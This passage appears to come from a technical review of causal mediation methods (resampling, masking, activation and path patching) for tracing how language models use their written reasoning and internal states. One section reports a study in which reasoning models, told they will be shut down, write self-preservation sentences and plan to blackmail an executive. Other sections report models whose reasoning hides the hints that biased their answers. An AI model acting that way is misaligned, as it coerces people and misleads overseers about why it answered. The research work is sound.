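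The two methods agreed only weakly. Their rank correlation averaged 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27), although it was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. The correlation was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40) for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that resampling tracks direct effects better over short distances.

However, their suppression blocks more than the direct route between two sentences. They describe it as masking attention to a sentence "from subsequent tokens", so the sentences in between also lose access to it and cannot relay its content through their hidden states. JeaniceK and colleagues evidently read the method the same way, since they say it differs from deletion only in position. It is therefore a whole-prefix mask with fixed text. The result is a direct effect if the mediator is the written words, but not if it is the hidden states of the intermediate tokens.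 Isolating the direct effect in that second case would require a pivot-only mask.

Both methods include relays through hidden states, so the correlation of 0.20 between them can't show how direct reading compares with those relays. Unlike suppression, resampling lets the words between two sentences change, which would fit the stronger agreement for nearby sentences, since they have less text between them. But the methods also differ in other ways. Resampling compares a sentence with a different sentence, while suppression compares it with no sentence. Resampling also measures whether a similar sentence appears later, while suppression measures the probabilities of exact words. Random variation in the continuations lowers the correlation further.

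The methods also pointed to different parts of the base-16 trace. Resampling picked out sentence 13, the suggestion to convert to decimal. The links that Bogdan and colleagues highlight from the suppression results run from the decision to recheck the answer of 20 (sentence 12) to the statement that the new result is 19 (sentence 43), and from there to the question of why the two differ (sentence 65). These links do not include sentence 13. This is what one would expect if sentence 13 mattered mainly because it started a calculation. Once the calculation is in the text, generating later sentences may require little attention to the suggestion that led to it.

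Their third method used only attention weights. Some heads concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues scored each sentence by how much attention it received from these heads. The scores take little compute, but they correlated only weakly with the sentences' later effects under resampling (0.22) and with their effects under suppression (0.19).

### When removed content comes back

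When a sentence is removed from a model's trace, the model may write the same thing a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to deal with this in *Thought Branches*. They argue more broadly for resampling, because a single trace is only one of many that the model could have written and is not enough to establish what caused a decision.

Macar and colleagues' main test puts a model in the role of a company's email assistant. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. A sentence's resilience is the number of times they had to resample before its content stayed out of the trace. They then calculated each sentence's importance using only continuations in which its content never returned.

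Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them hardly affected the decision (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. The ordinary importance score, which allows removed content to return, had been roughly equal for all types of sentence.

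The stricter score is no longer a simple total effect, because it selects continuations by what the model wrote later. A model that never again writes a sentence like "send Kyle an email making it clear that his affair will be exposed" has probably decided against blackmail, whatever the reason. Planning sentences might therefore get a high score even if the original sentence did little to cause the decision. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way, but it is evidence only about the written statements. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal states may differ from what it writes.

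They also tested whether it matters where replacement text comes from. They inserted sentences that might deter blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in another context. The rest came from resampling the model at that point.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect on nearby text, blackmail | Change of plan, blackmail | No effect on nearby text, whistleblowing | Change of plan, whistleblowing |
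|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences about half as often as other insertions, or less. In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan only slightly more often than the other insertions did. The effects on the final decision differed more, because the other insertions mostly had effects near zero while some types of resampled sentence eliminated the blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can make written reasoning seem less influential than it is, because the model detects that the text does not fit and corrects for it.

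*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) defends artificial edits as a way to test how a model handles text it did not write. Its method changes one reasoning step, cuts the trace there and makes the model continue. This resembles cases where a model receives wrong steps from tools, retrieved documents or other AI agents, which are increasingly common. Resampling is better suited to finding out what role a model's own sentence played.

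### Noise, cost and comparison

The main objection to resampling is that new traces vary for reasons unrelated to the source. Suppose a later sentence appears in about half of all continuations. With 100 continuations in each condition, the difference between the two estimated probabilities has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If only ten continuations in one condition pass the test for a different meaning, the standard error rises to about 17 points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their importance scores become unreliable at around ten continuations.

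Some of the effects they report are no larger than this. In the page-number problem, for instance, four earlier sentences each raised the probability of a later expression of doubt by 0.06 to 0.12. The standard error is smaller for sentences that appear very rarely or almost always, but an effect this small between a single pair of sentences could easily be due to chance. Averages over many sentences are more reliable.

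New traces are also hard to compare with the original, which is one reason DRTC uses fixed text. A resampled trace may have no sentence 43 to compare with the original's. Bogdan and colleagues search each new trace for the sentence closest in meaning and count it as a match if its similarity is above 0.8, but two matched sentences can still play different roles in the reasoning. Experimenters avoid this problem when the outcome is the final answer, because they can count answers however much the traces differ.

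Resampling also takes a lot of computation. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence of a 144-sentence trace produces 14,400 new texts, some of them thousands of tokens long. A whole-prefix mask needs only one run over the existing text for each sentence. Macar and colleagues consider the amount of computation the main limitation of their method, which they regard as better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

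Applying a mask to fixed text avoids the random variation between continuations, but it gives a precise estimate of a narrower effect. Even repeated measurements would not show how the source would have changed the words, because the text is held fixed each time.

### How much of a hint passes through the reasoning

Moving written reasoning from one prompt to another measures the text channel by itself. Macar and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions and a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested wrong answer. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint.

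Macar and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence, appended the text up to that point to the same question without the hint, and generated 100 continuations. The model could no longer read the hint, so any remaining influence had to come through the text of the trace. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it reconsidered less. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint biases many small choices as the model reasons.

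The traces they chose all ended in the hinted answer, so the hint probably influenced these traces more than it influences an average trace written with the hint. Toward the end, a trace may also state the answer outright. The gradual rise earlier is therefore better evidence for nudged reasoning than the high rates near the end.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both channels, also using reasoning that did not mention the hint. Let *x* be the question alone and x_h the question with a hint, and let *c* and c_h be the reasoning that the model writes for each. If p(x, c) is the probability of the hinted answer, the natural direct and indirect effects are

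NDE = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

NIE = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

averaged over questions. The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the original reasoning. The indirect effect changes only the reasoning, so it is the same quantity that a whole-prefix mask on fixed text leaves out, Y(0, W(1)) − Y(0, W(0)).

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the reasoning written in response to it, 30% with only the hint, and 55% with only that reasoning. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 45. The direct effect does not depend on a change in the written words, but it includes information that passes from the hint to the answer through the hidden states of the old reasoning's tokens, which can still attend to the hint.

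Zaman and Srivastava tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three question datasets. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and dataset, and it was often similar in size to the direct effect. The direct effect was larger for gemma-3-4b-it on two datasets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two.

The relative size of the two effects also depended on how the hint gave away the answer. The direct effect was generally larger when the answer appeared in metadata attached to the question, but the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the correct option in the example questions and the suggested option in the real one. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the answer is so obvious from the metadata that the model only has to justify it afterward, while the squares are subtler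 and influence the answer through the reasoning.

Larger models gave mixed results. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also had indirect effects above zero. But in Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the reasoning written with a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely, so the two channels apparently do not always push in the same direction.

These results have two weaknesses. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to decide whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the mentions in their manual check. Some of the reasoning counted as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it. The reasoning also sometimes stated an answer, which the model could copy, so an indirect effect above zero shows that the words changed the answer, but not that the model needed the steps of the argument.

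Macar and colleagues also estimated how much of a hiring bias passes through the text a model writes. Qwen3-8B read the same résumé under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders, and decided whether to offer an interview. Across eight résumés, differences in what the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. They calculated this figure with a regression on which kinds of sentences appeared, without resampling or moving text. The mediation was statistically significant for only five of the résumés.

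A regression can attribute an effect to a sentence when earlier text caused it. In an example from Macar and colleagues, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the decision is already settled by then. The 77.5% is therefore best read as the share of the bias that is predictable from the written text, which may be larger than the share the text causes.

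### Which effect should a faithfulness test use?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test faithfulness by comparing the factors in a model's explanations with those that change its answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job and chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations referred to age, skills and personality, but never to gender.

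Matton and colleagues argue that such a test should use direct effects, because the facts in a question can depend on one another. An applicant's age, for example, can affect how much experience they have. If the model's answer depends only on experience, changing the age and the stated experience together would still affect the answer. Age would have a large total effect, and the test would penalize an explanation for leaving it out, even though the model never used it. Matton and colleagues therefore change one fact and hold the others fixed.

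This direct effect still includes everything that happens inside the model. Matton and colleagues hold the other facts in the question fixed, but the model writes a new explanation and answer each time. The changed fact can reach the answer through the hidden states of later tokens and through the words the model writes. In the terms used for a source and a pivot, this is a total effect of the changed words in the question.

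Their argument does not apply to a test that holds the written reasoning fixed. If most of the hiring bias passes through what the model writes, such a test would miss most of it. An employer checking for discrimination needs to know whether the name changes the decision by any route.

Holding the reasoning fixed is useful for finding influence that does not pass through its text. If the direct effect is large, a reader cannot fully account for the answer from the reasoning alone, because the hint also affects the answer through hidden states.

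Zaman and Srivastava argue for including the indirect effect for the opposite reason. A common test counts reasoning as unfaithful if a hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it. By this standard, at least 80% of the reasoning from their smaller models was unfaithful. But when they replaced some of this reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They conclude that reasoning can contribute to the model's answer even when it leaves out the hint.

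This is a good argument against dismissing such reasoning as a story made up afterward, but the reasoning can still be an incomplete explanation. In the hiring experiment, statements that a candidate was overqualified were among those that pushed the model most strongly toward rejection. If a candidate's name makes the model more likely to write such a statement, the statement helps cause the rejection, but an employer who reads it can't tell that the name played a role.

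## Separating the routes by patching internal states

Resampling and masking can show that a name in a résumé changes a hiring decision, but they don't identify the attention heads or hidden states that carried that effect. To find those, researchers store internal states from one run of a model and insert them into another run. The effect they measure depends on which other states they allow to change in response.

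### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts like "The nurse said that". They measured bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. For "nurse", this ratio is 0.14, and replacing "nurse" with "man" raises it to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The average over all prompts was 112 for GPT-2 small and 0.12 for the same network with random weights, so the bias came from training.

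The first mediators tested were single neurons at the profession word. The indirect effect is the change in the model's output when the prompt keeps "nurse" but the neuron is set to its value for "man". The direct effect is the change when "man" replaces "nurse" in the prompt but the neuron is held at its value for "nurse".

Changing 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. But when the researchers changed each neuron alone, the effects added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 for all neurons together. They concluded that the neurons reinforce each other. Part of the gap may arise because the effect is measured as a ratio, and ratios multiply. Many small changes whose separate effects add up to 4 could together multiply the ratio by about e^4, or 55, even if the neurons don't interact.

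A second experiment tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" that she is the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. To measure a head's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept "she" but gave the head the weights it would have used for "he". Changing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. In every model except the smallest, more of the total effect passed through the attention weights than around them.

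Neither experiment separates the pivot's direct attention to the source from information relayed through intermediate tokens. In the first, the neurons are at the source, so changing all of them is equivalent to changing the word, and the direct effect is zero by definition. In the second, the changed word is the last in the prompt, so no other word in the prompt can relay information about it.

### Replacing one state and letting the rest respond

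The indirect effect of a neuron is an example of activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on input A and store the state of the chosen component.
2. Run the model on input B and record the output.
3. Run the model on B again, replacing the component's state with the stored one and computing everything after it as usual.
4. Subtract the output in step 2 from the output in step 3.

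Every later component that depends on the patched state can respond in step 3, so the difference is the state's total effect on the output through all routes.

For example, suppose a three-layer network has fixed attention weights and no MLPs. After layer 1, the state at token B contains information *b*. In layer 2, attention copies 0.5*b* from B to the pivot P and 0.6*b* from B to another token, C. In layer 3, attention copies another 0.1*b* from B to P, along with half of the 0.6*b* at C, so P ends with 0.9*b*. Patching B's state after layer 1 changes all of this 0.9*b*, including the 0.3*b* that passes through C.

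Later components can transform a patched state as well as pass it on. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-27B on prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", where the model must name the capital of the last city's country. The researchers took the output of two attention heads in layer 24 at the last token of a prompt about universities and telephone codes, and patched it into a prompt about cities and capitals. When the first prompt concerned Canada, the model often answered "Ottawa", although Canada's capital was not the correct answer to either prompt. Across these pairs, the capital of the patched country ranked among the top ten candidates at least 73% of the time, whereas without the patch it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The two heads evidently supplied the country, and later components retrieved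 its capital.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version of activation patching they call causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle" in this example, and then restored one hidden state at a time to its value from the undisturbed run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average.

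Restoring the output of one MLP or one attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLPs then recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention up to 1.6. Restoring several layers together makes weak effects visible, but it can't show which layer they come from. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) restores five layers at a time by default. Meng and colleagues left out direct effects, which they found noisy and uninformative.

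Activation patching needs a separate run for each state tested. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 hidden states, and Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten noise samples for each text.

Patching states throughout a model can suggest which route information takes. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, asked GPT-J questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and patched attention and MLP outputs at every layer and position. They scored each patch by averaging the proportional rise in the probability of the patched-in result and the proportional fall in the probability of the original result. Apart from the first MLP at the number tokens, the largest effects were at the last token, in attention layers 11–18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that attention carries information about the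 numbers to the last token, where the MLPs compute the result.

To test this, they patched between sums with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the late MLPs fell sharply, while the largest effects among the attention layers stayed much the same. This suggests that the late MLPs represent the result and that the attention outputs represent the numbers. But they patched only one state at a time, so the experiment did not directly show that those MLPs got their input from those attention layers.

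### Letting one connection carry the change

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed path patching to test connections between components. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the second input, they used the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. To test whether one attention head, the sender, directly affects another component, the receiver, they took these steps:

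1. Run the model on both sentences and store all the states.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its output from the other sentence and hold every other attention head at its original output. Recompute the MLPs, and record what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more, with the recorded value inserted at the receiver. Let everything after the receiver respond.
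4. Compare the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" with the gap in the ordinary run.

The receiver can be a head's query, key or value, or the final state that produces the logits. Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops them from passing the sender's change to the receiver. Step 3 measures how much the receiver's response matters.

Each test uses four runs, though all tests on the same pair of sentences can share the first two. With this sharing, testing all 144 heads against one receiver takes 290 runs per pair, or 58,000 for 200 pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs.

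The analysis began at the logits and worked backward. At the final "to", "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Other heads at "to", called S-inhibition heads, change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads get their information from the second "John", where earlier heads have detected that the name is repeated.

Some of those earlier heads attend directly to the first "John". Others attend to the next word, "went", where heads in still earlier layers have recorded that the previous word was "John". One route therefore runs from the first "John" to "went", then to the second "John", and then to "to". Masking only the pivot's attention to the first "John" would leave this route intact.

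The relay mostly carries the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues patched the heads at the second "John" using sentences with a different position signal. This shrank the logit gap at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% as much effect.

The full circuit has 26 heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with average values, the circuit kept 87% of the average logit gap. However, other heads can take over when the name movers are removed.

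### What counts as direct

As in the earlier three-token network, the size of a direct effect depends on which components the experimenter holds fixed. Wang and colleagues hold attention heads fixed but recompute MLPs, so a head's direct effect includes any processing of its output by later MLPs at the same position. Holding the MLPs fixed too would leave only what the head adds to the logits through the residual stream. Either way, a head at an earlier token has no direct effect on the logits at the pivot, because only another attention head can move its output to that position. Wang and colleagues therefore searched only the heads at "to" for direct effects on the output.

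This differs from the direct effect of a source on a pivot, which allows the pivot to read the source through attention. Suppose the source is the second "John" and the pivot is "to". The S-inhibition heads at "to" read "John" and change the queries of the name movers, also at "to". With a pivot-only mask, this influence is part of the direct effect because it starts with the pivot reading the source. In path patching, the S-inhibition heads affect the logits indirectly, through the name movers. The two methods can therefore give different direct effects for the same mechanism.

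### Testing any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of complete paths. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path. To change only the path through both layers, an experimenter replaces the *x* inside f₀, where f₀ is itself inside f₁:

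y′ = f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x

This takes two copies of f₀, one with the new input and one with the old. The copies solve the problem from the AZT example, where one variable needed two values at once. The number of copies grows with the number of paths, so in a large network experimenters have to group paths.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test explanations of a model's behavior. They gave the real text to the paths that were important according to the explanation and an unrelated text to the rest. If the model's prediction loss (a measure of error) stays the same on every example, the explanation scores 100%. If the result is no better than treating every tested path as unimportant, the explanation scores 0%.

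They tested induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase, in a two-layer network with attention but no MLPs. Given "I missed you so bad I missed you so", the model predicts "bad". In the standard account, a first-layer head records at "bad" that the previous word was "so". A second-layer head at the second "so" uses that record to find "bad" and copy it.

This account scored only 28.2%. The score rose to 48.6% when the researchers specified which token each route starts from and let that token also pass through the other first-layer heads. Letting the heads match as many as three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. Adding routes for a different behavior, in which one head tends to repeat any word that has already appeared, raised it to 73.5%.

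A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but other paths may produce the same effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority predicts the result perfectly, even if it leaves out many of the voters.

The choice of replacement input also affects what patching measures. In prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input that one head received lowered this to 82.5%, but giving the head a different number left it at 88.0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the head helps the model recognize that a number is present, whichever number it is. Noise removes that information, while a different number preserves it.

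### The severed-graph test

Meng and colleagues used a related method to test whether an effect passes through a certain kind of module. As before, they added noise to the subject and restored one hidden state at its last token. They also held the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values, so that the MLPs could not respond to the restored state, and measured how much of the state's effect remained.

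States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that a restored early state helps because MLPs in the middle layers use it to recall the fact, and that higher states already contain what those MLPs add. Holding the attention outputs at the same token fixed did not produce this pattern.

Recall still depends on attention. The researchers held attention fixed only at the subject's last token, so later tokens could still attend to the subject. Any effect on the answer had to use that later attention, since nothing else moves information to the end of the prompt. The test therefore separates routes by the modules they use at one position, but does not distinguish among the routes that later carry the information to other tokens.

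*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the severed-graph test on GPT-J. Patching had shown that the earliest attention layers had a strong effect at the subject's last token, unlike in GPT-2 XL, but the test still suggested that attention there was not an important mediator of recall. The pattern does not hold for every model, as the earlier results for Qwen-based models showed, or for every fact. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the important word in "Windows Media Player" was "Windows".

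Meng and colleagues also used causal tracing to choose where to edit a model's weights, and their edits worked well. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that edits can also succeed in layers that causal tracing does not identify. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence that tracing has found where a fact is stored.

### Isolating a complete path

The last step of Wang and colleagues' method lets everything after the receiver respond, so it combines all the paths that continue from there. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, follow a single path from the input to the logits. IPE stands for "Isolating Path Effects". If the first component, *a*, normally receives x_a and the experimenter replaces this with x′_a, its output changes by

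Δ_a = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

The next component on the path, *b*, receives its normal input plus this change, so its own output changes by

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

The calculation continues until it reaches the logits. Each component passes its change only to the next one on the path, and all other components keep their original values. In the two-layer network above, this gives the same result as changing one of the four copies of *x*, without copying the network.

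There are far too many paths to test individually, so Brunello and colleagues search backward from the logits. They extend a partial path only if its effect is above a threshold, assuming that extending a path never increases its effect. This saves computation but can miss an important path if opposite effects cancel in the partial path.

The method was tested against the circuit for the "Mary and John" task. At a threshold of 10⁻⁴, it found 97.5% of the circuit's components but only 47.6% of the connections between them.

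They also entered the method in a public benchmark for finding circuits. The benchmark's main score is higher when the selected connections preserve more of the model's performance.

| Method | GPT-2, names task | Qwen-2.5, names task | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Patching single connections | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| IPE, removing paths | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
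| IPE, replacing the input | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

On GPT-2, IPE with replaced inputs performed nearly as well as patching single connections, but on Qwen-2.5 it was only slightly better than chance. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few connections in the deeper model and would need a lower threshold or more candidates.

The benchmark scores connections, not paths, so it only partly tests the method. The researchers had to give each connection the sum of the scores of all the paths that use it, which discards the information the method was designed to find.

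### Reading routes from a single run

The methods above need many runs and usually a carefully matched second input. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduced UNPACK, which estimates routes from one unmodified run.

UNPACK treats the attention weights and the MLP neurons' activations as fixed at their values from that run. It first credits each component for what it adds to the predicted word's logit. It then divides an attention head's credit among the tokens the head read, according to how much each contributed to the head's output. From each of those tokens, the credit moves to earlier components, a third each through the head's query, key and value. This continues until all the credit reaches the input words.

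The resulting routes include token positions. For example, one starts at the second "John", passes through the first MLP there, and reaches an S-inhibition head at "to" through that head's value. Credit is split equally between query, key and value by convention. A route's credit does not estimate how much the prediction would change if the route were cut.

Chen and colleagues first checked scores for how strongly each component influences later ones. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they removed a component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or to all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, ranking components by score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by damage, with average correlations of 0.72 to 0.96. Each score is a sum over all positions and later components, so the result does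 not validate scores for individual routes.

They then tested whether UNPACK finds three types of connection that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. They ranked all the heads that feed a given head, leaving out those in the first layer:

| Connection | Median rank of the expected heads | How often found |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-detecting heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 1 | 95% |
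| Previous-token heads to induction heads' keys | 3 | 98% |

When first-layer heads were included, the S-inhibition heads fell to rank 3 and the previous-token heads to rank 7. To see why, Chen and colleagues ran UNPACK on similar sentences in which no name repeats. One duplicate-detecting head's share of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, while a first-layer head's share stayed at about 14%. Chen and colleagues suggest that first-layer heads contribute a constant background to every prediction, whether or not the task is present.

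A component can therefore receive a lot of credit without being important for the task, and researchers cannot detect this from a single run. Chen and colleagues needed a matched second prompt to tell whether a highly credited component was important. They had no such prompt for another task, in which GPT-2 must complete a range of years with a later year, so they could not make the same check. They recommend using UNPACK to choose promising routes, which researchers can then test by intervention.

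UNPACK needs only one run, but the number of scores it prepares grows with the number of heads per layer, the length of the text and the square of the number of layers. Listing individual routes takes more computation, so the program discards those with very little credit and may miss weak routes in deep models.

### Which methods keep token positions separate?

If a method reports only that one head feeds another, readers can't tell whether the information moved between tokens. For example, the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries stays at "to", where the name movers form those queries, but the connection from the duplicate-detecting heads to the S-inhibition heads' values carries information from the second "John" to "to".

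| Method | What it measures | Token positions |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis | Total downstream effect of chosen neurons or attention weights | One position only |
| Activation patching | Total downstream effect of one state | Locates the state, but merges all later routes |
| Severed-graph test | Effect of a state without certain modules at the same token | Locates the state, but merges the routes between tokens |
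| Path patching, Wang and colleagues | Effect of one head on another component | Separate up to the receiver, then merged |
| Path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Effect of any chosen set of paths | Separate if the experimenter specifies them |
| IPE | Effect of one complete path | Merged in the benchmark scores |
| UNPACK | Credit for each route in one run | Separate for routes, merged in the component scores |

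Keeping positions separate creates more possible routes and requires inputs that line up word for word. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names and averaged states only across sentences built from the same template. Long reasoning traces are much harder to align this way.

To measure the combined effect of the relays, an experimenter can patch the cached keys and values of all the intermediate tokens together, as in the experiment with the dots, without tracing individual routes. Patching smaller sets of tokens or layers can then narrow down where the information travels.

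## Why direct and indirect effects need not add up

Researchers often subtract the direct effect from the total effect and call the remainder the indirect effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does this for components of a language model. The subtraction is valid if the direct effect comes from runs that hold the mediators either in the state they have when they can read the source or in the state they have when they cannot. These two choices generally give different answers. They agreed in the three-token example only because that network is linear.

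### Two exact decompositions

The first entry in Y(1, M(0)) shows whether the pivot can read the source, and the second shows whether the intermediate tokens could. The four possible outcomes define four effects. An effect is "pure" if the other route stays closed during the comparison and "total" if it stays open.

| Effect | Formula |
|---|---|
| Pure direct | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) |
| Total direct | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) |
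| Pure indirect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) |
| Total indirect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) |

The total effect splits in two ways. The first is the sum that Richardson and Rotnitzky pointed out, in which Y(1, M(0)) cancels:

TE = [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] = pure direct + total indirect

In the second, Y(0, M(1)) cancels instead:

TE = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))] + [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] = total direct + pure indirect

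Both equations hold exactly in any network. They differ in which of the two routes opens first, and the effect through that route is the pure one. Peña likewise changes one variable at a time to divide the effect of a change in an employee's circumstances into three terms.

The two decompositions differ by an interaction term:

INT = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

Each total effect equals the corresponding pure effect plus the interaction, INT. The sum of the two pure effects therefore omits INT, and the sum of the two total effects counts it twice.

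Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect can give either of two quantities, depending on how the direct effect is measured. A pivot-only mask measures the total direct effect, because the intermediate tokens have already attended to the source. Subtracting this from the total effect leaves the pure indirect effect. The persona study instead swaps a component's output just before the final normalization, while later components keep the states they had without the patch. This measures the pure direct effect, so subtracting it from the total effect leaves the total indirect effect, which includes the interaction.

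Adding a product term to the equation from the three-token example gives Y = 0.3X + 0.5M + 0.25XM, with M = 0.8X. The pure direct effect is still 0.3 and the pure indirect effect 0.4, but the total effect is now 0.9, because the interaction contributes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) notes that with a product term like this, reversing the change does not simply reverse the sign of the natural effects. Here, letting the pivot read the source adds 0.3 if the intermediate tokens carry no information about it, but hiding the source from the pivot in an ordinary run, as a pivot-only mask does, removes 0.5.

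Attention can easily create such products because an attention score multiplies a query by a key. The pivot's attention to the source can change its query, and an intermediate token's attention to the source changes the key multiplied by that query.

The interaction also depends on how the researcher measures the outcome. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers whose logits are equal when both routes are closed, and each route adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. In logits, the direct effect is 2 whether or not the indirect route is open, so there is no interaction. In probabilities, the right answer goes from 50% with neither route to 88% with one and 98% with both. The pure direct effect is 38 percentage points, the total direct effect is 10, and the interaction is −28.

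### When either route is enough, and when both are needed

Two extreme cases show how misleading a single mask can be. In both, the outcome is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise.

| | Either route is enough | Both routes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | 1 | 1 |
| Direct route only | 1 | 0 |
| Indirect route only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither route | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
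| Pure direct effect | 1 | 0 |
| Total direct effect (pivot-only mask) | 0 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | 1 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |

The password example would belong in the left column if the final colon could copy "heron" equally well from the word itself or from the full stop. Hiding the word from only the colon or only the full stop would then not change the answer, because the colon could still copy it by the other route. Hiding the word from both would remove the answer completely, so a researcher who tried each mask only separately would wrongly conclude that the password has no influence on the answer.

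In the right column, the pivot-only mask removes the whole effect, but blocking the intermediate tokens would also have removed it. From the first result alone, the researcher might wrongly conclude that none of the effect passes through intermediate tokens. The same problem arises with Pearl's patient, whose drug works only with the aspirin that it leads the patient to take.

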